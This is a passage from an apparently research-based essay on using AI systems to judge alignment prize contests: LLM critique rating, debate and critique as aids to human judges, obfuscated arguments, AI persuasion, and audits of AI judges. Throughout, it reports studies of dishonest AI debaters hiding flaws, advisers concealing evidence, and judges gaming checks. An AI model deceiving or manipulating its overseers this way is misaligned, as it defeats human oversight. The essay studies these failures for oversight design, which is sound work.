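Cooper and colleagues ranked the models by how well they ordered pairs of critiques of the same argument. When a model put a pair in the wrong order, its penalty was the difference between Cooper's two ratings. The penalty was 0.6 for confusing a 0.9 with a 0.3, but only 0.02 for confusing a 0.45 with a 0.43. The average penalty was 0.173 for random guessing and 0.080, slightly less than half as much, for GPT-5, the best model.

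People still matched Cooper's ratings more closely than GPT-5 did on another measure, roughly the average gap between two sets of ratings. On the 209 critiques that Oesterheld and Cooper had both rated, the gap from Cooper's first ratings was 0.139 for Oesterheld and 0.208 for GPT-5. Two other raters were also closer to Cooper than GPT-5 was.

Letting a model reason at length before answering made little difference, slightly improving Claude Opus 4.1's ranking and slightly worsening Claude Sonnet 4's. The researchers suspect that companies train this reasoning mainly on mathematics and code, where they can check the answers, and that it does not carry over well to philosophy.

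Cooper and colleagues wrote up these results in September 2025, and companies have released much stronger models since. The researchers already thought the best models were beginning to approach expert performance, so newer ones may have reached it.

Good results on this dataset would be imperfect evidence of good judgement. Critiques written by models were disproportionately weak, and the long ones written by the researchers were almost always strong. A model that gave high ratings to long critiques in a human style could therefore do fairly well without following any of the arguments. However, the researchers made the test harder by deliberately adding some critiques on which the best LLM judges had disagreed.

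The test also measures agreement with a few people who work together and may share mistakes. To see how firm their ratings were, they rated 52 critiques separately, then discussed them in meetings for seven or eight hours. Most of the large disagreements shrank, and only three remained large. Raters who disagreed about whether one critique's conclusion was correct still largely agreed on how strong the critique was. This suggests that contest judges can sometimes assess an argument fairly without first settling the question it addresses.

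Judging a whole essay is harder than rating one critique, because the judge must also decide which of the essay's arguments matter and whether they are new. Agents4Science used LLMs to screen whole papers, but nearly two-thirds of the papers were about AI and machine learning, and the organisers did not report separate results for conceptual work.

Many of the raters' disagreements arose because they interpreted an argument differently or were unsure which objections its author had already considered. Organisers can supply some of this context in advance, as the Alignment Research Center did with its list of counterexamples. It would probably be easier for an LLM to test a proposal against a written objection than to judge whether the proposal was promising without such a list.

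## AI critiques and debate as help for human judges

A judge who cannot assess an entry unaided may still be able to assess a specific objection to it. Few people could have refereed Poincaré's prize paper, but once he had noticed that his two surfaces might cross, many more mathematicians could have confirmed it. An organiser could therefore have AI systems look for objections and leave the decisions to people.

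### One critic or two advocates

In the simpler procedure, one AI reads the entry, identifies a flaw, and explains where it occurs and why it matters. The judge checks that passage, accepts or rejects the objection, and then scores the entry.

AI critiques and debate help human judges only if flaws are easier to confirm than to find. That is usually true of a software bug, which may take days to find but seconds to demonstrate with the right input. It is less true when a critique is subtly wrong. Claude Opus 4 praised the precision of a mistaken critique of the Aunt Dahlia argument, and a tired human judge might have done the same.

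Debate adds a second AI to answer the first. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed it as a way to train AI systems on tasks too complicated for people to judge directly. Their basic version has five steps:

1. Two AIs see the same question.
2. Each states an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements.
4. A human reads the exchange and picks the AI that said the most useful true thing.
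5. One AI's gain is the other's loss, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

In their example, two debaters are asked where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't have to compare every destination, because the debaters follow only the line of argument they disagree on.

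Debate favours the truth only if it is "harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues call this their central claim and say only experiments can show whether it holds in a particular setting.

If it does hold, a judge with limited abilities can settle very large questions. Suppose Alice claims that there are 78,499 prime numbers below a million, which is one too many. Bob asks her how many there are in each half of the range. Her two figures have to add up to her total, so at least one is wrong, and Bob challenges a wrong one in the same way. After about 20 halvings they are arguing over a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime. Irving and colleagues proved that, with perfect debaters, a judge who can do only quick calculations could settle any problem in PSPACE, which is roughly the set of problems a computer can solve with limited memory and unlimited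 time. They stressed that the proof was only an analogy for debates with human judges.

The first experiment in "AI Safety via Debate" used an image classifier as the judge, which had to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels. With random pixels, it was right 59.4% of the time. When an honest debater and a liar took turns choosing the pixels, and the liar had to name a false digit in advance, the honest debater won 88.9% of the time. That fell to 74.4% when the liar could change its answer during the debate, which is a good reason to make both sides commit to a position before they argue.

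In the debate game, a debater can win by refuting any one of the opponent's points. This rule suits prize judging badly because an essay can contain a mistake and still deserve a prize. An organiser would have to give the debaters a narrower question, such as whether a particular objection defeats the essay's main argument.

### Flaws that people would have missed

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI trained language models to criticise summaries of short texts. In one example, a summary placed a story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that the kingdom is in a video game. Anyone can confirm this at once by looking back at the story, because the king's name is Minecraft Steve.

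With a model's help, people found about 50% more flaws in summaries. When someone had written a summary to mislead, they found the intended flaw 50% more often with help than without it.

Assisted people reported about as many flaws straight from the model as unaided people found by themselves, but added only about half as many of their own. The model may have already mentioned the flaws they would otherwise have found, or they may have searched less hard once they had a list. A contest judge could guard against the second possibility by writing down objections before reading the AI's.

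Saunders and colleagues found that larger models wrote more helpful critiques, although their own summaries were also harder to criticise. But the models' ability to explain flaws showed no clear sign of catching up with their ability to tell good answers from bad ones. The models probably still had relevant knowledge that never appeared in their critiques. So if an AI critic finds nothing wrong with an entry, that is only weak evidence that the entry is sound.

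### Judges who had not read the story

Early experiments on debate gave the debaters information that the judge lacked. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), 19 people, most of them university debaters, stood in for powerful AI systems. Two debaters read a science-fiction story and argued for different answers to a hard question about it, one right and one wrong. The judge had not read the story and saw only their arguments and the short passages they quoted. For comparison, other judges questioned a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time. Judges were right in 84% of the debates and 74% of the sessions with one adviser, and the debates were about a third shorter.

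The researchers scored each judge by the rule

S = log₂(p) − 0.05t

where p is the probability that the judge finally gave to the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge asked for another round. A judge who stops at once with 80% on the correct answer scores −0.32. If one more round would raise this to 90%, the score improves to −0.20, so the round is worth its cost. The rule rewards judges for being accurate, for being honest about their confidence and for saving time. A prize panel cannot use it on an open question, because nobody knows which answer's probability to enter for p.

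In 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence. When judges heard from a single adviser instead, 52% of their errors happened because the adviser had hidden the relevant evidence. Michael and colleagues expected the advantage of debate to grow as AI improved, because more skilled debaters would miss less and a more skilled adviser would be better at hiding evidence. But when they replaced the human debaters with GPT-4, debate did no better than a single adviser.

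*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), by Akbir Khan and colleagues, provided stronger evidence for AI debaters. The researchers again hid the text from the judge. Debate helped both human judges and weaker AI judges, and the judges did even better when the researchers made the debaters more persuasive.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) used AI judges and added tasks in mathematics, coding, logic and answering questions about images. Debate beat a single adviser on every task when the adviser argued for a randomly chosen side. But *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) points out that debate in the 2024 study was not consistently better than letting the judge answer alone when the debaters had no information the judge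 lacked.

That last comparison is the closest to a prize, since the panel already has the whole essay. The debaters can help only by thinking of something the judges would have missed. Carro and colleagues also cite *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), which found that debate helps only when the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. It is unclear whether AI systems have this advantage over alignment experts, since human raters still did better than GPT-5 in Cooper and colleagues' tests.

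### Beliefs that judges bring with them

People who judge alignment essays usually have opinions about the subject already. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested debate with judges who already had opinions. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics, and asked them to decide whether claims were true. Experts had already checked the 121 claims against journal articles.

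Debates between two copies of GPT-4o raised the judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%. With a single adviser, accuracy fell from 61.4% to 60.0%. Debate's advantage was about 15 percentage points for people with mainstream views. For sceptics it was under five points, which could easily have been chance.

A single adviser arguing for a falsehood also misled judges more often than a debate did. Judges who had started out right ended up right only 49.3% of the time after hearing such an adviser, while in debates they switched to the wrong answer in only about 12 to 20% of cases, depending on how confident they had been.

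Carro and colleagues ran a larger study, with 507 people and Claude Opus 4.5 as both debaters. The questions were about unfamiliar science and technology, such as whether American policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft or only supported early research. The researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief about the general topic. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser did not change it significantly.

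The improvement is smaller than it looks because each question had two possible answers, so judges who forgot everything and guessed would have risen to 50% anyway. Small groups did better, with accuracy rising from 45.8% to 65.3% when the researchers combined several judges' answers after a debate and gave more weight to confident ones. Discussing the question after reading the debate didn't help groups, whose accuracy stayed at about 62 to 63%, and discussion had been similarly unhelpful on the grant panels. A contest that uses debates could reasonably have its judges vote without meeting.

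The debates helped AI judges less reliably. Without planted beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4% after reading the debates, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could have been due to chance. Both models could probably already answer many of the questions correctly, which left little room to improve.

Judges can also respond to style. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had AI debaters argue about which suspect was guilty in four detective stories with known culprits. They then rewrote one side's speeches to be longer, use more jargon, contain logical fallacies or lean on first impressions. Across 369 judges, the rewriting moved verdicts 8.6 points towards that side, whether or not it was accusing the real culprit. No change had a clear effect by itself.

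This probably overstates the danger in a live debate. The researchers kept only rewrites that had swayed at least one AI judge, and they left the other side's speeches unchanged, so the opponent could not point out a new fallacy or translate the jargon. Exposing such tricks is supposed to be the main benefit of having an opponent.

### Every experiment had an answer key

In all these debates, the experimenters had an answer key and hid it from the judges, so they could count how often judges reached the right answer. Irving and colleagues had suggested testing debate this way, by replacing a debater who "thinks better" than the judge with one who "knows more". This setup is practical for experiments, but it differs from judging a prize in two respects.

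First, the debaters in the story experiments could quote a passage that settled the question, but an AI debating whether an ELK proposal is promising has no such passage to quote. It may still help by finding a contradiction or a missing step, but the experiments do not show how much of debate's benefit came from good reasoning rather than good quotations.

Second, nobody can measure accuracy on a question with no known answer. If judges agree more after a debate about an alignment essay, the debate may have helped them see the truth or persuaded them all of the same mistake. In the experiments, even the controversial claims about COVID-19 had agreed labels. Carro and colleagues wrote their own true and false statements, and no experts in the relevant fields checked them. The experiments are therefore indirect evidence about prizes. They justify trying debate in a contest, but an organiser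 cannot use them to predict how many decisions it would improve.

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) uses more realistic disagreements than earlier work. Two AI experts answered difficult questions independently, and the researchers kept only the questions on which the experts disagreed. They then compared ordinary debate with a procedure in which the two experts try to work out the answer together. A contest organiser might also prefer to start from real disagreements, because an AI assigned to attack a good essay has a reason to invent objections.

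### When neither side can find the flaw

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano tested debate with human debaters and judges and found a problem that better judges would not solve. A dishonest debater can often make what they called an obfuscated argument, a long argument with a fatal error that is very hard to locate.

Suppose two AIs are debating whether a number with hundreds of digits is prime, and it is the product of two large primes. The honest debater can run a quick test which shows that the number is not prime, but the test does not reveal the factors and the judge cannot follow it. The dishonest debater divides the possible values of the smaller factor into 100 ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. Exactly one of these 100 claims is false, but nobody can tell which one without factoring the number, and that could take longer than anyone can wait.

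Bob always knew which half to challenge when he and Alice were counting primes, but the honest debater here can only guess, and will pick the false claim one time in 100. Saying that there must be a mistake somewhere does not help, because a dishonest debater could say the same about a sound argument.

Asking for smaller steps may not help either. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an argument short enough for an AI to check can become far too long for the AI to write out when every step must be simple enough for a person to follow.

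*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), by Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras, changes the honest debater's task. One debater, the prover, still breaks the question into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives the probability that each claim is true, so it doesn't have to say which one is false. The prover must then argue that the probability of one claim is too high or too low, and the debate continues with that claim.

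In the factoring example, the estimator can give each of the 100 claims a 99% chance of being true. The next step is like a bet at those odds. If the prover says that a probability is too low, it wins one point when the claim is true and loses 99 when the claim is false. If the prover, like the estimator, cannot tell which claim is false, it has to choose at random. It will then win 99 times in 100 and lose once, so it will break even on average.

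The proof requires the argument to be stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of its steps don't change its conclusion. Otherwise a dishonest estimator could attack a sound argument in the same way. Suppose an argument has 100 independent steps, all true and all necessary. If the estimator gives each one 99%, the chance that they all hold appears to be only 37%, and the prover may struggle to show that any single estimate is one percentage point too low. An honest prover therefore needs an argument that doesn't rely on so many steps at once.

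It is unclear how many conceptual arguments about AI meet this condition. One reader admired the proof but still thought it should not much change anyone's view of how serious a problem obfuscated arguments are for methods that break questions into parts. A length limit is a cruder protection for a prize. An entrant can still hide a mistake in 500 words, but the judge has fewer places to look.

### A panel that pays for being persuaded

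Open Philanthropy's judges gave two-thirds of their marks for changes in their own beliefs. If an AI helps such a judge, some of the change may be due to the AI's skill at persuasion.

That skill is now considerable. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In one experiment, people rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite competitive debaters, who chose the topics and spent about eight hours on paid research. They moved opinions 8.3 points more than a chat about something else did, and AI moved opinions 4.6 points further.

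The AI's advantage seems to come from making more claims. It made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to messages of human length at human speed, it made about 12 and was no more persuasive than the debaters, who had by then practised against it. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. People were also very poor at noticing falsehoods, as the share of false claims in a conversation had almost no correlation (0.05) with their sense that the other side had made things up.

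These were ordinary people discussing policy. Alignment experts might be harder to persuade on their own subject, but *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) gives some reason to doubt it. In that study, AI systems were as persuasive arguing for falsehoods as for truths when the listener was unsure. They were less persuasive arguing for falsehoods only when the listener was already confident of the truth. Judges of an open question are mostly unsure, and if one is confident, nobody can check whether the confidence is justified.

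A panel that pays for belief change should measure the essay's effect separately from the AI's. Suppose a judge puts the chance of AGI by 2043 at 20% before reading an essay, 25% after reading it and 40% after a discussion with an AI that defends it. If the judge records only the first and last figures, the essay gets credit for 20 percentage points, of which 15 came from the discussion. Recording the middle figure as well avoids this and takes almost no effort. An organiser could also limit the AI to one short message for each side instead of an open conversation.

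Waiting before giving the final score might also help, but it would probably weaken the effect of good arguments as well as bad ones. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4.

### An AI breaker and a human referee

Judging is easier when the AI has to defeat an entry with one precise objection, as the breaker did in the ELK contest. In the following invented example, an AI plays the breaker.

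An entrant proposes training two reporters separately and rewarding them for giving the same answers to questions that people cannot check. The entrant argues that the truth should be the easiest answer for both to agree on, because there is only one truth and many possible mistakes. The AI must describe, in 100 words or fewer, a bad reporter that this training could produce. As in the ELK contest, the bad reporter must do as well in training as an honest one but fail where people would be fooled. The human judge then decides only whether the counterexample is coherent and new.

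The AI first suggests that both reporters might always say the diamond is safe, in which case they would agree. The judge rejects this counterexample because the training includes thefts that people can plainly see, and these reporters would get those cases wrong. If the judge had overlooked this, a second AI defending the entry could have pointed it out.

The AI next suggests that both reporters might be human simulators, each repeating what a person watching the video would believe. This suggestion is coherent because the two reporters would always agree. But the Alignment Research Center described the human simulator before the contest, so the entry does not qualify for a prize.

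The entrant then adds a second camera and trains two reporters, each on answers from people who watched a different camera. If each reporter copies its own group, the two will disagree whenever a thief fools only one camera. The AI replies that both reporters can draw on the predictor's calculations about both cameras. They could therefore copy an imaginary person who watches both videos, and a thief who blocks both cameras would fool both reporters.

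The judge can confirm fairly quickly that this is coherent, but it is harder to say whether it is new. It resembles the old human simulator, except that the person the reporters copy never gave any of the training answers. The Center's judges struggled with similar cases in 2022. An AI could list the closest published counterexamples and explain how each one differs, but the judge would still have to decide how much difference is enough to make it new.

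In this example, the judge ruled on three short objections without having to think of any of them, but depended on the AI to keep looking. If the AI had stopped after its first attempt, the entrant might have won $5,000 for a proposal that the oldest counterexample defeats.

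## Checking an AI judge without an answer key

An organiser who relies on an AI to find objections or score entries needs to know roughly how often it fails. There are four ways to check this without an answer key, though a bad judge could pass any of them. The organiser can compare the AI's verdicts with a past panel's, plant flaws in entries to see whether the AI notices, wait years for better-informed verdicts, or have people judge a random sample again.

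### Agreement with a past panel

The easiest check is to give the AI the entries from a finished contest and compare its choices with the panel's. Because most entries lose, the raw rate of agreement means very little. An AI that rejected all 135 Worldviews essays without reading them would agree with the panel on 129 of them, or 96%.

Measuring an AI judge's scores by squared error has a similar problem. The critiques that Cooper and colleagues collected had an average rating of a bit over 0.3, and a judge that gave every critique this average would have had a lower squared error than all but a few of the leading models. Checking whether the AI ranks entries correctly is better, because a judge that gives every entry the same score would do no better than chance.

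An AI that ranks entries as the panel did may have learned the panel's bias. All six Worldviews winners argued for less risk or later AGI than many in the field expected, so an AI that just preferred sceptical essays would seem to judge quite well. An organiser could test for this by giving it pairs of essays that argue equally well for opposite conclusions. The AI may also have read the list of winners during training and be repeating the verdicts. Contests that finished after its training are safer tests.

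It is also hard to say how much agreement is enough, because that depends on how often people agree with each other. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 chose the same chatbot answer as a person in 68% of 39,716 comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. That result is excellent if two people would agree 70% of the time, but poor if they would agree 95% of the time.

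### When the human judges disagree

Several recent methods therefore compare the AI with individual human raters instead of treating the panel's verdict as the truth. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) leaves out one person at a time and checks whether the AI agrees with the remaining raters about as well as that person does. If it does so for at least half of the people, the test supports using the AI in place of a human rater. But everyone has to rate the same entries, which is unusual in a large contest.

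*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removed that requirement. The test repeatedly draws three human ratings for each item, replaces one of them with the AI's, and measures how much agreement drops, on the usual scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect). By default, the AI passes if the test shows that replacing a person increases disagreement by less than 10%. For example, if human agreement is 0.4, disagreement is 0.6, so agreement must drop by less than 0.06.

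AI judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations of judge and dataset with the researchers' default prompt, and in 95 when each judge used its best prompt. The results depended heavily on the task. None of the 11 models passed on a dataset about persuasion, which is probably the closest to judging essays. The human raters' agreement on that dataset was 0.31, and replacing one of them with an AI reduced it to 0.18 at best.

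One image dataset also had correct answers, so Omar and colleagues could use them to check the test. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as a typical person passed, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

However, the test becomes too easy when people hardly agree. In a panel of three, two of the three pairs of raters include the AI. If the AI answers at random, those pairs agree only by chance, and the panel's agreement falls to roughly a third of what it was. If agreement starts at 0.4, it falls by about 0.27, far more than the permitted 0.06. If it starts at 0.05, it falls by only about 0.03, while the permitted loss is nearly 0.1, so the random judge can pass. Omar and colleagues found that this starts to happen when human agreement is below 0.1, and they recommend using the test only when agreement is at least 0.2. In the grant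 study by Forscher and colleagues, a single reviewer had a reliability of about 0.08 on a similar scale, and a panel with agreement that low could not tell an organiser much about an AI judge.

The test also favours the majority. In simulations with two groups of raters with different views, an AI that followed the larger group usually passed, while one that followed the smaller group rarely did when the larger group dominated. If most of a panel thinks alignment needs a scientific revolution, an AI whose ratings reflect that view will look like a good replacement for any panel member. Omar and colleagues suggest testing each group separately, but this needs at least three ratings per entry from each group, more than most panels could supply.

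Some disagreement comes from forcing people to choose one score. A judge may think an essay deserves either a 6 or a 7 and write down 6. An AI that gives it a 7 then looks mistaken. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) recommends asking raters for every answer they consider reasonable. Across 11 rating tasks, the usual method of asking for one answer sometimes selected AI judges that performed as much as 31% worse than those selected with the recommended method. Contest judges could easily record a range, but an AI could then pass by always giving a score in the middle.

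### Planted flaws

Planting a flaw in an essay gives the organiser a small answer key, because they only need to know that the altered version is worse, not whether the original is right. For example, Elliot Nelson's shutdown argument applies to a machine that is unsure of its objective. If an organiser deleted that condition, the essay would claim that any machine has a reason to accept shutdown, which Nelson's reasoning contradicts. A competent judge should notice the flaw and give the altered version a lower score.

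For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. His first set was too easy, so he made the errors subtler, partly by deleting information that readers needed. The best AI system found 71 and the worst found 30. Together, the systems found 93, so an organiser might gain a lot by using several different models.

All seven errors that every system missed were omissions. In one case, Litvak had removed the authors' statement that they had reported all their measures and exclusions. Without that statement, a reader should wonder whether they had left out inconvenient results. Omissions are a serious concern for conceptual work because essays often fail by not considering an obvious objection.

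An AI could do well on this check by criticising everything. Without extra reasoning, GPT-5.5 found 66 of the errors but made 704 comments, about 70 per paper. Litvak did not measure how many of those comments were wrong, and some probably identified real faults in the original papers. An organiser should therefore also give the AI the unaltered essays, in separate sessions, and check that it scores them higher than the altered ones, because an AI that criticises both versions equally has not shown that it understood the flaw.

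Planted flaws may also differ from the mistakes people really make. In *FLAWS* (2025), a language model makes them more relevant by listing a paper's main claims and then altering the text to undermine one of them. This produced over 13,000 errors in 623 papers. But whoever plants a flaw has to know that it is a flaw, so nobody will plant a mistaken premise that every alignment researcher shares, and an AI with the same premise can get a perfect score. The check also doesn't show whether the AI would recognise an unusually good idea.

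### Verdicts reached years later

Later researchers may know things that neither the panel nor the AI knew, so their verdicts can expose errors that both made. But later researchers have judged very few alignment entries. Elliott Thornley's theorems passed academic review and his training method has had early tests, but nobody seems to have re-examined the 106 entries that won nothing in the same contest.

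An AI could also pass this check because its training data shows who became famous. If it ranks Thornley's essay first, the reason may be that the data included his later papers. Removing his name would help only a little, since the model could recognise the argument. It is easier to test whether an author's status affects an AI's judgement. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) assigned manuscripts to authors at highly ranked institutions or at invented ones that sounded small, and a contest organiser could do the same.

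When a later event serves as the verdict, luck matters too. Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues (2025) point out in *WOMAC* that weaker forecasters often win prediction contests by chance. Suppose an event has a true probability of 5% and happens anyway. A good forecaster who said 6% has a squared error of 0.88, while a worse one who said 30% has an error of 0.49. This luck mostly cancels out over hundreds of questions, but the Worldviews Contest had only two.

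Srinivasan and colleagues reduce the noise by scoring each forecaster against a combination of the other forecasters' predictions, weighted by how well those predictions fit past outcomes. This method worked better than scoring against outcomes alone on real forecasting data, but it needs many settled questions to set the weights. If the best forecasters share a mistake, that mistake becomes part of the standard.

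### Auditing a random sample

An audit sample is a random subset of AI-judged entries that humans judge again to measure the AI's errors. Of the four checks, only this one uses the contest's own entries with the current panel, so the AI cannot have memorised the verdicts. The human judges must not see the AI's scores first, because that may bias their own scores towards the AI's.

Suppose an AI gives 1,000 entries an average score of 5.2. Human judges rescore 100 of them, chosen at random, and their scores are 0.6 lower on average. The best estimate of what humans would have given all 1,000 entries is

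mean AI score over all entries + mean of (human − AI) over the audited entries = 5.2 + (−0.6) = 4.6

Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) credits it to Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023) and describes a growing number of uses in evaluating AI.

The method is worthwhile only if the AI's scores track the humans' fairly closely. If the difference between human and AI scores typically varies by 1.5 points from entry to entry, the standard error is about 1.5/√100, or 0.15, and the true average probably lies between 4.3 and 4.9. If the human scores themselves vary by 2 points, using them alone would give a standard error of 0.2. The AI therefore makes the estimate somewhat more precise, but if its errors varied by 3 points, including it would make the estimate worse. A later version, PPI++, avoids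 this by adjusting the AI's influence. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives its formula in a form equivalent to

estimate = human mean on audited entries + λ × (AI mean on the rest − AI mean on audited entries)

where λ is close to 0 for an uninformative AI and larger for a useful one.

This corrects the average but cannot correct individual awards. Subtracting 0.6 from every score leaves the entries in the same order, so it would not change any winner in a contest with ranked prizes. Individual errors could also be much larger than the average of −0.6. For example, the AI might have overrated half the entries by 3 points and underrated the other half by 1.8. After the correction, it would still overrate the first half by 2.4 points and would underrate the second half by 2.4.

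The AI's errors can also differ between kinds of entries. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), three people rescored a random sample of work that participants had produced with language models. The AI judge had scored work made with GPT models 0.33 points too high and work made with Claude 0.16 points too high. Subtracting the same amount from both would still slightly favor people who had used GPT.

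Reusing a correction in a new setting is even riskier. Fiedler compared two models' answers to biology questions and found that using the same correction for both could lead to a confident but wrong conclusion about which model was more accurate. So an organiser should not use last year's audit to correct this year's scores, or assume that an audit of essays on AGI timing also applies to essays on catastrophe.

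Some methods do adjust individual scores. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) does this using a small number of human ratings, and the adjusted scores matched people's judgements better than the raw ones on every dataset tested. An organiser could use the adjusted scores to choose which entries people read next. But they are still predictions of what a human would say, and they are most likely to be wrong about entries with unusual strengths.

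### Screening 1,000 entries

Suppose the full panel would choose 20 of 1,000 entries for prizes if it read them all. An AI passes 200 entries to the panel, including 16 of those 20. The panel reads 80% fewer entries but misses four that it would have chosen.

To check the AI, the organiser has people read 100 of the 800 rejected entries, chosen at random. The chance that they find none of the four is

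(700/800) × (699/799) × (698/798) × (697/797) ≈ 0.59

So the audit misses all four good entries about 59% of the time. Even if the AI had rejected 20 good entries, the audit would miss them all about 7% of the time. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the four, people would have to read about 420 of the rejected entries, and the AI would then spare them 38% of the reading instead of 80%. They would still find only about two of the four on average. The sample of 30 suggested earlier for the AI Alignment Awards would be enough only because it was meant to detect a much worse screener, one that had rejected so many deserving entries that they made up a tenth of its rejects.

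Nor can the organiser easily estimate how many deserving entries there were. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes a correction for yes-or-no judges based on two rates. Sensitivity is the share of good entries the AI passes, here 16/20, or 80%. Specificity is the share of the others it rejects, here 796/980, or 81.2%. The corrected share of deserving entries is

(pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1) = (0.2 + 0.812 − 1) / (0.8 + 0.812 − 1) ≈ 0.02

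or 20 in 1,000, which is right. But if the organiser had put specificity at 80%, just over one percentage point too low, the answer would have been zero. Measuring sensitivity is harder still, because a random sample of 100 entries would contain about two deserving ones.

A random audit can therefore expose a terrible screener, but passing one does not show that a screener is good. Reading the entries just below the AI's cutoff is a better way to recover missed entries. If three of the four missed entries were among the next 100 in the AI's ranking, the panel would recover them by reading 300 entries instead of 200. This fails if the AI wrongly ranks some kind of argument near the bottom. Planted flaws would not reveal that either, but the organiser could mix in a few strong essays in unfamiliar styles and see where the AI ranks them.

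Appeals can reach those entries because authors know things about their own work that random sampling doesn't use. The AI would have to give each rejected entrant a short reason, and the entrant could reply in up to 100 words explaining what the AI had misread. At two minutes per reply, a person could check 200 replies in under seven hours. Many authors of weak essays would appeal, and some authors of strong ones, especially newcomers, would accept the rejection. Still, an organiser who lets an AI reject entries that no person has read should offer appeals, even after a clean audit.

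Losing four good entries out of 20 may also be no worse than human screening. In the NeurIPS experiments, each committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. To compare the two methods fairly, organizers could have human screeners choose 200 from the same entries, then count how many of the panel's eventual winners each method kept.

### Past contests as test data

None of the four alignment contests has published enough for a proper test.

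| Contest | Entries available | Verdicts available | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Alignment Prize | Many, since entries had to appear online | 17 prizes, most with brief reasons | A full list of entries; judges' scores |
| ELK prize | Ideas from the main families, plus proposals that authors posted | 32 prizes and 24 honourable mentions | Most losing proposals; a decision on each |
| AI Alignment Awards | Winning entries | Seven prizes with comments, plus honourable mentions | Losing entries; judges' scores |
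| AI Worldviews Contest | Essays that authors posted | Six ranked winners | Essays kept private; scores and reasons |

For long essays, the Worldviews Contest comes closest to a usable test of an AI judge, because many entrants posted their essays. But it had only six winners, so a good AI judge and a mediocre one could easily get the same result by luck. An AI that picked six of the 135 essays at random would match at least one winner about 24% of the time, and a second human panel would probably have matched fewer than two winners.

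The ELK prize has more verdicts, and its counterexamples are published, so researchers could test whether an AI finds the objection that the Center used. They would need the losing proposals and their authors' permission. They would also have to account for the Center changing its standards halfway through.

The most complete set for testing an AI judge may be the Berlin Academy's printed essays of 1780, together with the judges' opinion of which were good. The AI would have to understand eighteenth-century prose. Matching the judges' verdicts too closely would be a bad sign, since they may have favoured one answer.

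For arguments about AI, the best existing substitute for an answer key is the dataset by Cooper and colleagues, though it contains ratings of critiques rather than whole entries. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) used 763 of its human-written critiques to test models as raters. The original prompt was not public, so the researchers had to write their own instructions for the models, and their scores can't be compared with the published ones.

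A new contest could supply the missing data. Omar and colleagues found that about 100 items with at least three human ratings each are often sufficient for their test. If three judges each spent 15 minutes per essay on 100 short essays, the judging would take 75 hours in total. The organiser would have to record the scores before the judges discussed the essays, and ask entrants when they submit whether researchers may use their essays even if they lose.
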